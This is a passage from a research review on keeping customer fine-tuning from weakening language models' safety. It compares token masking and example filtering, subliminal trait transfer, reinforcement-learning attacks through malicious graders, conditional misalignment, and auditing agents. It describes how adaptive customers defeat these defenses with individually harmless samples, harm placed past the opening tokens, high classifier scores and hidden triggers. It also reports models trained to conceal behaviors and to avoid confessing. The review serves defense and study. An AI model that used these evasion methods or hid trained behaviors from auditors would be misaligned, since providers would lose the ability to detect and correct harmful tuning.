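Masking and replacement remove the same tokens from the loss, so the difference between their results comes from what the model reads. The masked model had never been trained to write a labeled medical token, but because it had read those tokens, it needed less than a quarter of the fine-tuning data that the replacement model did.

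Replacement also made it easier to teach refusals. Rathi and Radford trained chat versions of the models to refuse medical questions and answer other questions. The replacement model refused new medical questions about twice as often as a model pretrained on unfiltered text, but did not refuse ordinary requests noticeably more often. The masked model refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model pretrained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

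Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to distinguish tokens it trained on from tokens it did not. The filtered models were poor at telling two medical specialties apart, which supports this explanation. It may also explain why masking gave a weaker result, since medical text is more familiar to a model that has processed it throughout pretraining.

### Why refusals are a different problem

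Masking a dangerous recipe in a customer's file withholds something the model may already know. Rathi and Radford's models couldn't answer medical questions well because they had never learned enough medicine, so anyone who wanted to restore that ability had to supply the knowledge. A customer who fine-tunes an aligned chat model usually doesn't have to, because the model learned the harmful material in pretraining and alignment taught it not to share it. In Qi, Panda and colleagues' tests, the base version of Llama-2-7B already answered most harmful requests.

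The provider needs to protect the model's tendency to refuse, which the model can lose by learning from tokens that contain no dangerous knowledge. An agreeable opening or the first item of a list may be enough. Removing this tendency also takes far less data than teaching dangerous knowledge. A hundred harmful examples can remove most refusals, so a few unmasked tokens in each example could matter a great deal.

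Replacement would also prevent the model from learning to continue after harmful text, which might make it seem safer for a customer's file, but the customer's remaining sentences would then follow a gap that never occurs in real use. Whether hiding tokens helps in fine-tuning probably depends on what the provider wants to keep out of the model.

### Masking private strings

In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) tested several of these choices as ways to keep a model from memorizing private details in code during fine-tuning. Their method masks short runs of tokens to which a public reference model assigns very low probability, such as a random recovery code, and leaves ordinary lines of code unmasked.

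The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 11,250 coding conversations. These contained 100 invented private values, such as account numbers and file paths, and each value appeared 100 times. An attacker then gave the model roughly the first three-quarters of a value and sampled 128 completions. The results depended closely on how much of the private text the mask had covered:

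| Private tokens masked | Values approximately recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| 59% | 32.7% |
| 79% | 21.3% |
| 95% | 5.3% |
| 98% | 2.3% |
| All, using perfect labels | 0.0% |

With perfect labels, the attack recovered nothing, even though the model's training input included every private value. Most of the leakage in the other rows therefore came from tokens that the mask missed. Harmful advice would be harder to contain with a loss mask, because the sentences around a harmful instruction often reveal what it was, whereas code reveals little about a random account number within it.

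In one run, Tyagi and colleagues also prevented the model from reading the tokens whose loss they masked. The attack recovered 4.0% of the values, compared with an average of 2.3% over three runs with the loss mask alone, so hiding the tokens had no visible benefit, although it made a large difference in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Tyagi and colleagues tested whether the model could reproduce random strings, which it must have learned to write, while Rathi and Radford tested medical ability, which a model can gain partly by reading.

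Deleting every example that contained a selected token gave similar privacy, with 2.0% of values recovered, but left only 293 of the 11,250 conversations. A model trained on them solved 28% of the coding tasks, compared with 67% after loss masking. The researchers kept the number of training steps the same, so the model saw each conversation about 77 times instead of twice, which may have lowered its score further.

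Tyagi and colleagues warn that their method comes with no formal privacy guarantee, because a model may still learn masked information from its context or from repeated exposure. They do prove a narrower result. Suppose the method masks every run of $n$ tokens whose average surprise reaches a threshold $\tau$. If a string of $m$ tokens stays completely unmasked, the reference model must give it a probability of at least

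$$\exp\!\left(-n\,\tau\left\lceil \frac{m}{n}\right\rceil\right)$$

With runs of four tokens, a threshold of 3 and a string of eight tokens, this is $e^{-24}$, or about 4 in 100 billion. So a string could be very hard to guess and still go unmasked. The result also concerns only the reference model, so it doesn't limit what the customer's model learns. It doesn't generally apply to the rule in the main privacy tests either, because that rule masked a token only when four overlapping runs were all surprising.

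Surprise has the advantage over TAME's scores of not requiring a model that is already misaligned. When Tyagi and colleagues used it to rank whole answers, bad medical advice scored higher than safer advice 89% of the time, and insecure code scored higher than secure code 66% of the time. They did not train models on data masked by surprise, so it is unclear whether such masking could prevent emergent misalignment.

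### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In all of these cases, a careful reader could in principle identify the unwanted text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that harmful influence can also come from data that contains no such text. A "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment can spread in the same way.

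The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. A customer could meet that condition by using the provider's own model as the teacher to write the training data, and a system prompt is enough to give the teacher its trait.

More data can make the effect stronger. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on restricted, unrelated data from a teacher with an "evil" system prompt. The students gave unsafe answers to 11% of test questions after 10,000 examples, 23% after 20,000 and 34% after 40,000. The rate was 2% for a student whose teacher had no such prompt. A provider that tested only a small sample of the file could miss the problem.

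Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to a small number of "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different traits would continue the same text differently. They proposed masking those tokens, and later studies confirm that this weakens the transfer but doesn't fully stop it. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), researchers trained students on numbers from two teachers with opposite animal preferences. Masking the 12% of tokens where the teachers diverged left 14% of the original transfer. Training on those tokens alone produced slightly more transfer than training on all tokens.

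Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tried the same mask on more realistic data. They made two versions of a Qwen model, one more willing to accept a risk of human harm in order to meet a business goal and one less willing. Both wrote correct answers to ordinary science questions, and the researchers trained students built on different base models on those answers. Only about 2% of the tokens were divergence tokens. The table shows how often each student avoided the harmful option in a set of management decisions:

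| Student | Tokens masked | Taught by harm-avoiding model | Taught by harm-accepting model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

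The mask narrowed the gap between the two students by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite, with no significant loss of accuracy on exam questions. But a provider cares mostly about the student of the harm-accepting model. The mask made that student about nine points safer for Granite but hardly changed it for Qwen, where nearly all of the narrowing came from the other student becoming less careful.

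This trait also differs from a loss of refusals. The students' willingness to answer openly harmful requests did not consistently follow their teachers' attitudes, so a standard safety test might have missed the difference.

Finding divergence tokens requires comparing the teacher with a second one, and a provider that receives only a customer's file has neither. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, point out that existing defenses, including this mask, require knowing which trait to look for. They instead search for a change in the weights that appears consistently when the same base model is trained on several datasets from one teacher. A single customer file would not provide enough datasets for this.

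Masking can fail even when the provider knows exactly which word to mask. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, removed a teacher model's favored name from the loss while training a student on the teacher's outputs. The student's probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level. The preference had passed through other tokens that the model represents similarly, and masking those too stopped the transfer.

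The wider mask did not work for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false claims. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency when the words that signal agreement and correction were masked. But Madl's students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, while a customer's file contains only the tokens the teacher chose, so this transfer may be weaker in customer fine-tuning.

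Some settings that protect refusals may make hidden transfer worse. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA damaged refusals far less than full fine-tuning did when the training data was a small harmless file. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for hidden transfer. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time if it was fully fine-tuned and 87% of the time if it was trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Penalties that kept the weights close to their original values also strengthened the transfer.

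A penalty aimed at a specific trait can work better. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how far a student model was moving toward a known trait and penalized only that movement. This cut the share of malicious answers from 29.6% to 6.5% with little loss of accuracy on the number task. But the provider must know the trait before training starts, and a customer with a hidden purpose has no reason to reveal it.

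## Whether finer granularity itself explains the gains

Segment-level defenses beat example-level ones in most published comparisons, but the defenses compared usually differed in more than the size of the unit. A clean test would vary only whether the defense acts on whole examples or on parts of them, and would keep the harm scores, the amount of text removed and the treatment of the removed text the same. Two experiments come close, but neither meets every condition.

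### What else changed

In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, the plain filter and STAR-DSS use the same safety classifier, so a better classifier can't explain the difference between them. But STAR-DSS also adds a KL penalty and replaces the filter's keep-or-drop decision with a graded weight. The HEx-PHI safety scores after training on wholly harmful data show what is missing:

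| | One verdict per response | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 56% (plain filter) | No result |
| KL penalty | No result | 72% (STAR-DSS) |

If a KL penalty with one score per response also reached about 72%, the running score would have added nothing here. That is plausible, because the responses in this file are harmful from start to finish and the running score stays near zero throughout, so it barely distinguishes one part of a response from another.

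The evidence for finer scoring is stronger when a harmful response ends by denying any harm. In that setting, updating the score more often generally produced safer models when the KL penalty was held constant. But the longest segment Peng and colleagues tried was 15 words. They did not test a single score for the whole response, which is the comparison that matters here.

TOSS and SEAL get their harm scores from different sources, and the discard budget probably hurt SEAL. Li and colleagues fixed the discarded share at 10% for every method, so TOSS masked 10% of the tokens and SEAL dropped 10% of the examples. About 20% of the examples were harmful, so SEAL would have kept about half of them even with a perfect ranking. In Shen and colleagues' own test, SEAL dropped 20% of the examples.

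TOSS may not have faced the same limit. Two of the four harmful responses that Li and colleagues print to illustrate their masks are only one sentence long. If harmful responses were half as long on average as ordinary ones, they would make up about 11% of the file's tokens, and a 10% mask could cover nearly all of them.

Results on files with a larger share of harmful examples fit this explanation. When harmful examples made up 30%, 50% or 70% of the data, neither discard budget was large enough to cover them all, and TOSS's lead over SEAL shrank from 19 points to between 4 and 10 on HEx-PHI, and from 31 points to between 9 and 20 on Anthropic HH. TOSS still led every time, and it also led when Li and colleagues varied the discarded share, so the budget probably explains only part of its lead.

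In TAME, Masud and Parvez showed that masking high-scoring tokens prevented emergent misalignment and that masking random tokens didn't. They did not test dropping the 40% of examples with the highest average scores. Every example in their file contained bad advice, so the remaining examples might well have caused misalignment too. But without that test, the experiment shows only that the choice of tokens matters.

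### The same scores applied to whole examples

Li and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of granularity alone in fine-tuning. They averaged TOSS's token scores over each response and dropped the examples with the highest averages, keeping the reference models, the customer's file and the evaluation the same. This example-level version did substantially worse than TOSS.

This is good evidence that TOSS works better on tokens than on examples, but if both versions removed 10%, it has the same budget problem as the comparison with SEAL. The test also counts against only one example-level rule, averaging, which is weak because a long, useful answer with one dangerous paragraph can have a low average. It didn't try better rules, such as ranking each response by its worst passage.

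The main TOSS data were also poorly suited to showing a benefit from finer granularity, because few responses would have mixed useful and harmful text. Li and colleagues' benign file should have been a better test, since they blame the loss of safety from benign data on harmful influence scattered through good examples. On that file, the finer unit did more for usefulness than for safety. TOSS and SEAL practically tied on HEx-PHI, but on general instructions TOSS won 61% of comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, against 52% for SEAL.

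A fair comparison also has to account for the effect of training on less data. Wu and colleagues built two versions of DataShield, one that removes examples and one that masks stretches of text, and compared each with a control that removed or masked the same amount at random. Such controls separate the benefit of choosing the right data to remove from the benefit of removing any data, at both levels.

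### Rathi and Radford's threshold sweep

The other close comparison comes from pretraining. Rathi and Radford wanted models that knew little medicine but still knew biology. They varied the thresholds of a token classifier and a document classifier to remove between 3% and 50% of all training tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology text, meaning that it preserved more of the knowledge they wanted to keep.

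The comparison used the same training corpus and model size, and the two classifiers shared the same underlying network. The sweep covers many thresholds, so the result doesn't depend on one favorable budget. However, Claude Sonnet 4 labeled whole documents, while the token labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into features that people can interpret. The two sets of labels may separate medicine from biology differently. But token classifiers trained on Claude's labels for whole documents or sentences made only slightly worse filters, so the source of the labels is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

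Web documents suit token filtering because they mix topics. The token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents, and 37% of documents were more than a tenth medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. A response in a customer's file is shorter and answers one prompt, so it may be much less mixed. Refusals are also easier to lose than medical knowledge is to gain, so a better trade-off between medicine and biology doesn't guarantee a better trade-off between safety and a customer's task.

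The gap between document filtering and token filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering left a model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the compute. With token filtering, the model was only about as good as one trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. But this version of token filtering also hid the medical tokens from the model by replacing them, so its larger effect reflects both hiding text and selecting it more finely.

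### When smaller units save good text

With a perfect detector, filtering smaller units saves the most good text when only a small part of a response is harmful. If 10% of a 300-token response is harmful, a perfect mask keeps the 270 good tokens that dropping the whole response would discard. If 90% is harmful, it keeps only 30.

Real detectors make mistakes, and token labels are noisier than document labels. Rathi and Radford measured their classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are medical with the share of medical items that the classifier flags. On test data, the token classifier scored 0.894 and the document classifier 0.941. The scores are based on different labels, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they give a realistic starting point.

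Suppose, then, that a token classifier gets 11% of tokens wrong and an example classifier gets 6% of examples wrong, with both kinds of mistake equally common. For a 300-token response, the average results would be:

| Harmful share of the response | Good tokens lost, whole examples | Good tokens lost, single tokens | Harmful tokens kept, whole examples | Harmful tokens kept, single tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
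| 0% | 18 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 254 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 28 | 3 | 16 | 30 |

Compared with example filtering, token masking saves 224 good tokens in the mostly good response and lets through about one more harmful token. In the mostly harmful response, it saves 25 good tokens but lets through almost twice as much harmful text. In a clean response, it loses nearly twice as much good text because it makes more mistakes.

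In a file that contains only clean responses and responses that are 10% harmful, token masking would therefore save good text only if more than about 6% of the responses were mixed. Many careless customers' files may contain a smaller share than that. The calculation favors the example classifier in one respect, because it doesn't account for short harmful passages being harder to notice than long ones. If the classifier caught only half of the mixed responses, it would lose 135 good tokens and keep 15 harmful ones per mixed response on average.

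Averages also don't show how errors are distributed across harmful answers. An example classifier lets through a few complete answers, including the opening words that cause much of the damage, while a token classifier lets through fragments of every answer. These studies don't establish which weakens refusals more.

The benefit customers would notice has been modest so far. TOSS scored about two points higher than SEAL on GSM8K after training on the math mixture, and the two tied at 63.1% on MMLU after training on the main file.

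### How much label noise matters

When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the token classifier's labels, filtering became much less effective, with the steepest losses at low error rates. Lowering the threshold can make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, but it also damages wanted abilities, and the approach works best with larger models.

With document labels, too, the threshold that classifies best may not protect the model best. In *DETER* (2026), which also tries to keep medical knowledge out of a model, the threshold with the best F1 would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. The researchers instead removed the highest-scoring documents until they had cut 20% of all tokens.

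Token classifiers also recovered better from bad labels. Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier and used its output to train a larger one. The larger classifier outperformed its teacher at the token level but was consistently worse at the document level. This may be because each document supplies hundreds of token labels, which gives random mistakes more chance to average out, but Rathi and Radford did not test this explanation. Token labels may be hard to define for harmful content, because people can often agree that a whole answer is dangerous without agreeing which of its words are.

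### What the finer unit costs

| Defense | Reading the customer's file | Extra models | Harmful data the provider must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain filter | One classifier call per response | Safety classifier | None |
| STAR-DSS | One call per five words | Safety classifier and frozen aligned model | None |
| SEAL | Trains a selector on the file | Selector | None, but needs safe examples |
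| TOSS | Two models read each response | Harmful model and task model | About 1,300 examples in one test |
| DR-SFT | Two models read each response | Misaligned copy and frozen aligned model | 500 to 2,500 examples |
| TAME | One model reads each response up to three times, with different adapter strengths | Adapter that already causes misalignment | Enough to create the adapter |

For a 200-word response, a plain filter calls the classifier once. STAR-DSS calls it 40 times at its usual setting, which updates the score every five words, and 200 times if it updates after every word. At the speeds Peng and colleagues measured on eight processors with their 2-billion-parameter classifier, 10,000 math solutions would take about 25 minutes at the usual setting and two hours with an update every word. With an 8-billion-parameter classifier, the usual setting would take 66 minutes. A plain filter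 using the smaller classifier should take less than the nine minutes needed for an update every 15 words.

This added time is small next to a training run that lasts hours, and the provider can score one batch while the model trains on the previous one. The timings leave out the extra time STAR-DSS needs to get the aligned model's predictions on the customer's text for its KL penalty. Filtering, by contrast, shortens training by removing examples.

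Selecting data in finer units doesn't always take more computing time. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, TOSS needed less time than SEAL, which acts on whole examples. SEAL is slower because it trains a selector, which is unrelated to the size of the unit it acts on.

Obtaining harmful data may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. TOSS requires the provider to supply its own harmful answers, whereas a ready-made safety classifier relies on labels that others have already collected. With too few harmful answers, the basic version of TOSS can do worse than no defense.

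### Small models, shared judges and few repeats

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. The model in Peng and colleagues' main comparisons, Masud and Parvez's student models, and Rathi and Radford's models all had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but those date from 2023 and 2024. Token selection might be more valuable for larger models, as it was in pretraining. But larger models might also learn more from the few harmful tokens that a mask misses, a possibility Rathi and Radford raise for filtering in general.

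The three fine-tuning studies all used GPT-4o as a judge, so a bias in that model could affect all of them. Li and colleagues' preference judgments are especially hard to interpret as a measure of quality. Some of the refusals they print from TOSS and TOSS-Pro address the user as a small child, including one that says "Oh, sweetie!" Such an answer can still win a preference comparison when the instruction is harmful.

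Repeated training runs are rare. Masud and Parvez, who trained each model once, give a 95% interval of 3.0% to 14.9% for Llama's misalignment rate after ordinary training, and 0.0% to 1.1% after masking the top tokens. The intervals don't overlap, but they reflect only variation in the questions and answers, not variation between training runs. The result tables from Li and colleagues and from Peng and colleagues don't include the spread across training runs. A lead of three or four points could disappear with another seed, though the missing spread matters little for a lead of 40 points.

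The independent tests of TOSS by Chen and colleagues and of STAR-DSS by Zhang and colleagues don't isolate the effect of granularity, because each compares complete defenses that differ in several ways. *DETER* reimplements both document filtering and Rathi and Radford's token filtering, with a stricter rule for which tokens count as medical. Like Rathi and Radford's work, it concerns pretraining, so Li and colleagues' averaging test remains the closest comparison for customer fine-tuning.

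## How the defenses fare against customers who adapt

Most of the experiments so far used data from people who had not studied the defense. An adaptive customer looks for an assumption the defense relies on and sends data that violates it.

| Assumption | Defenses that need it | Tests by attackers who knew the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows in a single example | Plain filter, commercial file screening | Several |
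| Harm sits at known positions or in known words | Deep Token, PACT | Some for opening tokens, none for PACT |
| The classifier's score falls when harm begins | STAR-DSS | None |
| Harm resembles what a reference model learned | TOSS, DR-SFT | None |
| Harm enters through responses in the customer's file | All of the above | Attackers can switch to reinforcement learning |

There seems to be no published test in which an attacker knew that the provider used PACT, STAR-DSS, TOSS or DR-SFT and shaped the data to defeat it. These defenses did well against disguised data, but the disguises were designed to beat other defenses.

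### When no single example is harmful

A plain filter fails if its classifier passes a harmful example, as Granite Guardian did 34% of the time with altered responses. A better classifier could fix that, but not the problem that Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, where every sample is harmless and only the whole collection teaches the model something harmful. In their tests on OpenAI's service, tuned versions of GPT-4o correctly answered 82% to 100% of prohibited multiple-choice questions despite two added monitors that judged each exchange separately. The monitors did cut the success of two older attacks to between 16% and 34%.

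The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions, and Davies and colleagues don't consider this the most practical attack, but the argument behind it is more general. If a check evaluates each prompt and response in isolation, it can't distinguish an attacker's sample from an identical one that an honest customer might send. It must accept both or reject both, and rejecting them would make the service useless for ordinary data. The harm lies in a pattern across samples, which the check never receives as input.

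Scoring smaller pieces doesn't remove this limit. Even when each token has its own weight, that weight usually still has the form

$$w_{ij} = f(x_i, y_i, j)$$

Everything on the right comes from example *i*, so three hundred scores for a response contain no more information about the rest of the file than one score does. STAR-DSS's classifier would rate the text safe at every point, so training would proceed almost normally. DR-SFT's weights would probably stay near 1 too, because Davies and colleagues used responses that the original model could plausibly have written.

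TOSS ranks all the tokens together to set its cutoff, but each token's score still comes from one example. The limit is less strict for SEAL and TOSS-Pro, which train on the customer's file, so one example can affect another's score. Even so, SEAL measures conflict with safe data and TOSS-Pro measures resemblance to harmful data, and neither checks for a pattern spread over harmless examples.

A provider could also limit how much fine-tuning can change the model, regardless of the data. To stop this kind of attack, the limit would have to block small, systematic changes in ordinary answers, which are the kind of changes many customers pay for.

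### When the opening no longer decides the answer

Deep Token protects the first five tokens of each answer, on the theory that a model that starts to refuse will go on refusing. Kazdan, Puri and colleagues tested that theory in *No, of Course I Can!* (ICLR 2026). They first showed that several older attacks with harmless-looking data did depend on how an answer opens, since having an aligned model write the first several tokens was enough to block them.

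An attack by Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked deeper in the response and defeated this defense on open-weight models. Through commercial fine-tuning services, it succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o and 72% of the time on Claude Haiku. Before the attack, the rates were 9% and 1%, according to an earlier version of their paper. OpenAI paid the researchers a $2,000 bounty, and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability.

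The commercial results don't show that either company was protecting the opening tokens in this way. The defense on the open-weight models also acted while the model was answering, whereas Deep Token acts during training. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) tests Deep Token's constraint more directly. Its attack used only benign data and reached a 92% success rate on Llama-2-7B with the constraint active. Qi, Panda and colleagues had held the rate to 4.6% on the chat version of that model after training on openly harmful examples.

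The two results are compatible because the constraint measures only changes to tokens in the customer's file. The model's refusals of harmful requests that aren't in the file can therefore weaken while the constrained tokens look normal. PACT has the same gap because it keeps refusal words likely at positions in the customer's responses but doesn't control what the model learns to write after them.

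### When the running score stays high

In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, Peng and colleagues tested STAR-DSS on two altered responses, but neither was designed to keep the running score high while the model read harmful text.

A customer who got harmful text scored as safe would largely disable the defense. Partial success could be enough, because a score of 0.5 still leaves half the usual weight on harmful tokens.

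The classifiers in these experiments are public, so a customer could study them without uploading anything. A private classifier would make that harder. Combining classifiers might also help, both for these defenses and for a plain filter. But Peng and colleagues found that running scores changed in similar ways across classifiers, so the classifiers may make some of the same mistakes.

### When the reference model has never seen the harm

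TOSS and DR-SFT have one advantage over a public classifier: the provider can keep its reference models secret, so a customer can't calculate the scores directly. A customer who knows which public datasets the provider used might still be able to approximate the scores.

Li and colleagues trained the harmful model in TOSS on a limited range of material, focused on categories such as crime, violence, abuse and offensive queries. An adaptive customer would look for harm outside that range. DR-SFT already struggled with most mixed examples, even though they were not designed to defeat it.

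TOSS-Pro might close some of these gaps, because it retrains the harmful model on the customer's most suspicious examples. But this retraining also gives the customer some influence over the model that scores the file. It is unclear which effect would matter more against a customer who understood the procedure.

### Reinforcement learning without responses to filter

In reinforcement learning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader (a program or model that scores answers), but no responses to imitate. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This leaves no customer-written responses for an example-level filter to drop or a segment-level defense to mask.

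Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, calculates the weight of answer *i* from its score $R_i$ and the average $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$ of the scores for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

If a malicious grader gives three refusals a score of 0 and one harmful response a score of 1, each refusal gets a weight of −0.58 and the harmful response gets 1.73. Every token in a response gets the same weight. Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the provider's model writes the responses, and the customer's grader determines how strongly the model is trained on each one.

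The provider can still screen the prompts, inspect the grader and check the answers the model writes during training. A classifier could stop harmful answers from receiving positive weights, which would be an example-level defense, or a running score could lower the weight on parts of them. Both would again be vulnerable to classifier misses. A grader is also harder to judge than a written response, because its effect depends on what the model writes.

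In *TokenBuncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that, with similar computing power, harmful reinforcement learning made three open-weight models more willing to answer harmful requests than supervised fine-tuning did, while preserving more of their general ability. The prompts were openly harmful, so a commercial service that screened prompts might have rejected them.

Their defense, also called TokenBuncher, hardens the model before the customer's training starts. Reinforcement learning needs answers that differ. If all four answers in the example were the same refusal, they would all score 0, and the grader would give the model nothing to learn from. TokenBuncher therefore reduces the model's uncertainty on harmful prompts, measured by entropy:

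$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the next token is $v$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens split it evenly. The researchers first tried minimizing entropy directly, but this cut harmful answers on HarmBench only from 46% to 37% for the smallest model. The low entropy didn't carry over to all of the attacker's prompts.

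TokenBuncher uses reinforcement learning to reward low entropy on answers to 10,000 harmful prompts and penalize changes in the model's behavior on 800 harmless ones. It also adds random noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens. If an attacker later moves probability away from the refusal, the noise grows and the model tends to produce nonsense.

The table gives the range of harmful answers after attacks on the three models with four reinforcement learning algorithms. StrongREJECT is another set of harmful requests.

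| Defense | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43–57% | 68–86% |
| Four earlier hardening methods | 27–65% | 46–86% |
| TokenBuncher | 0–1.3% | 0–1.9% |

TokenBuncher had little effect on math accuracy, and the models' compliance with safe requests fell by 2 to 3 percentage points on a test of excessive refusals.

The TokenBuncher study, unlike those of STAR-DSS, TOSS and DR-SFT, includes attackers who know the defense. Changing the attack's settings, length or reward raised the rate of harmful answers to at most about 3%. Using harmful prompts very different from the provider's raised it to about 14% on both tests. Adding a tenth of this new material to TokenBuncher's training cut the rates to 0.5% and 0%, but the provider would need to know about that type of prompt in advance.

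TokenBuncher also does not replace defenses against supervised fine-tuning. Feng, Wei and colleagues found that attackers who began with supervised training could recover some harmful behavior, though the model got worse at math. They suggest combining TokenBuncher with a defense designed for supervised attacks.

### Harmful models that pass standard tests

Testing the finished model, regardless of how the harm entered it, can fail even when nobody tries to hide anything, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked the models questions unrelated to programming. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

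The results changed when the prompts resembled the coding tasks in the training data. With 20% insecure code, the misalignment rates were 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1. With 90%, they were 25% and 43%. Each figure averages three training runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Even 5% insecure code caused some misalignment on these prompts.

A filter that removes most harmful examples but misses a few leaves a diluted file of this kind. The provider might then see a good score on a standard test and conclude that the filter worked. Later training on good data can also hide misbehavior from standard tests. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations could look aligned in these tests but still misbehave when prompts resembled the code. The repairs that Guo and colleagues made with a few safety examples might therefore be less complete than they look. Dubiński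 and colleagues did not test segment-level defenses, so it is unclear whether masks leave similar behavior.

Better tests would vary the context and use the customer's data to decide what to ask. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, to compare ways of finding those behaviors. The most effective tools used other models to generate diverse prompts. Success depended greatly on how the model had learned the behavior. Behaviors learned from demonstrations were harder to find than those learned from synthetic documents, and training the models not to confess made them harder still. Supervised fine-tuning files consist of demonstrations, so providers face the harder case.

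Looking inside the model may help when the tester doesn't know what context to try. *CANARY* (2026) searches a tuned model's hidden states for traces of harmful training. The paper argues that when only 1% to 5% of the examples are harmful, the damage may not appear in ordinary outputs but can already be visible in those states. A provider can inspect them, but a customer who only calls the model through a commercial service can't.

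### Auditing the whole job

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 access to the customer's dataset and to the model before and after tuning. The agent could read examples, question both models and run harmful requests before scoring the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10.

They tested it on eight attacks and five benign jobs, with 20 audits of each. Basic content moderation had missed all eight attacks. The table shows how many audits of harmful jobs raised an alarm when the researchers set the threshold to allow no false alarms or 1% false alarms:

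| What the agent could use | Detected, no false alarms | Detected, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and harmful requests adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools, including summaries of the whole dataset | 6.2% | 56.2% |

Reading the data made the agent's tests of the model much more useful, because it could work out which prompts might reveal a hidden behavior. Summaries of the full dataset helped it find small amounts of harmful data that a sample could miss. The agent detected every type of attack it was tested on at least some of the time, including Kazdan and colleagues' attack, but it was not tested on Davies and colleagues' attack.

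The 56.2% detection rate is fragile. There were only 100 audits of benign jobs, so the two columns differ by a single false alarm. Allowing that alarm raised detection from 6% to 56% for the agent with all tools. Results looked more stable when another agent reviewed ten separate audits. With access only to the data and the models, this approach detected 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

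Even a false-alarm rate of 1% could be a burden. Suppose 10 of 10,000 jobs are malicious. At the headline rates, the agent would catch five or six of them and flag about 100 harmless jobs, so only about one alarm in 20 would be correct. A provider would need people or a second check to separate the real alarms from the false ones.

Some of those false alarms might be useful. Egler and colleagues counted training on Alpaca as benign, but it can weaken a model's refusals, and the agent sometimes detected this damage. An audit can therefore detect weakened refusals caused by benign data, which a text filter cannot. The provider would still have to decide whether to repair the model or block a customer who had done nothing wrong.

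Adaptive customers could also target the agent. The researchers' attempts to distract it failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. An auditor who reviews samples together may also miss the pattern. Davies and colleagues made the pattern in their data harder to detect across samples and found that a model could still learn from the data.

### Watching the model in use

A customer who wants harmful answers must eventually ask the model for them, which gives the provider another chance to intervene. Monitoring those requests can catch a planted trigger that no test included, because the customer has to use the trigger to get the answers.

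Some evidence suggests that commercial safeguards stop simpler attacks. In the earlier paper by Kazdan and colleagues, OpenAI blocked a file of openly harmful data. Two older attacks that had worked on open-weight models left GPT-4o with success rates of 1% and 6%, below the 9% before tuning. The researchers suspect that OpenAI moderates tuned models more strictly, but they could not see its safeguards.

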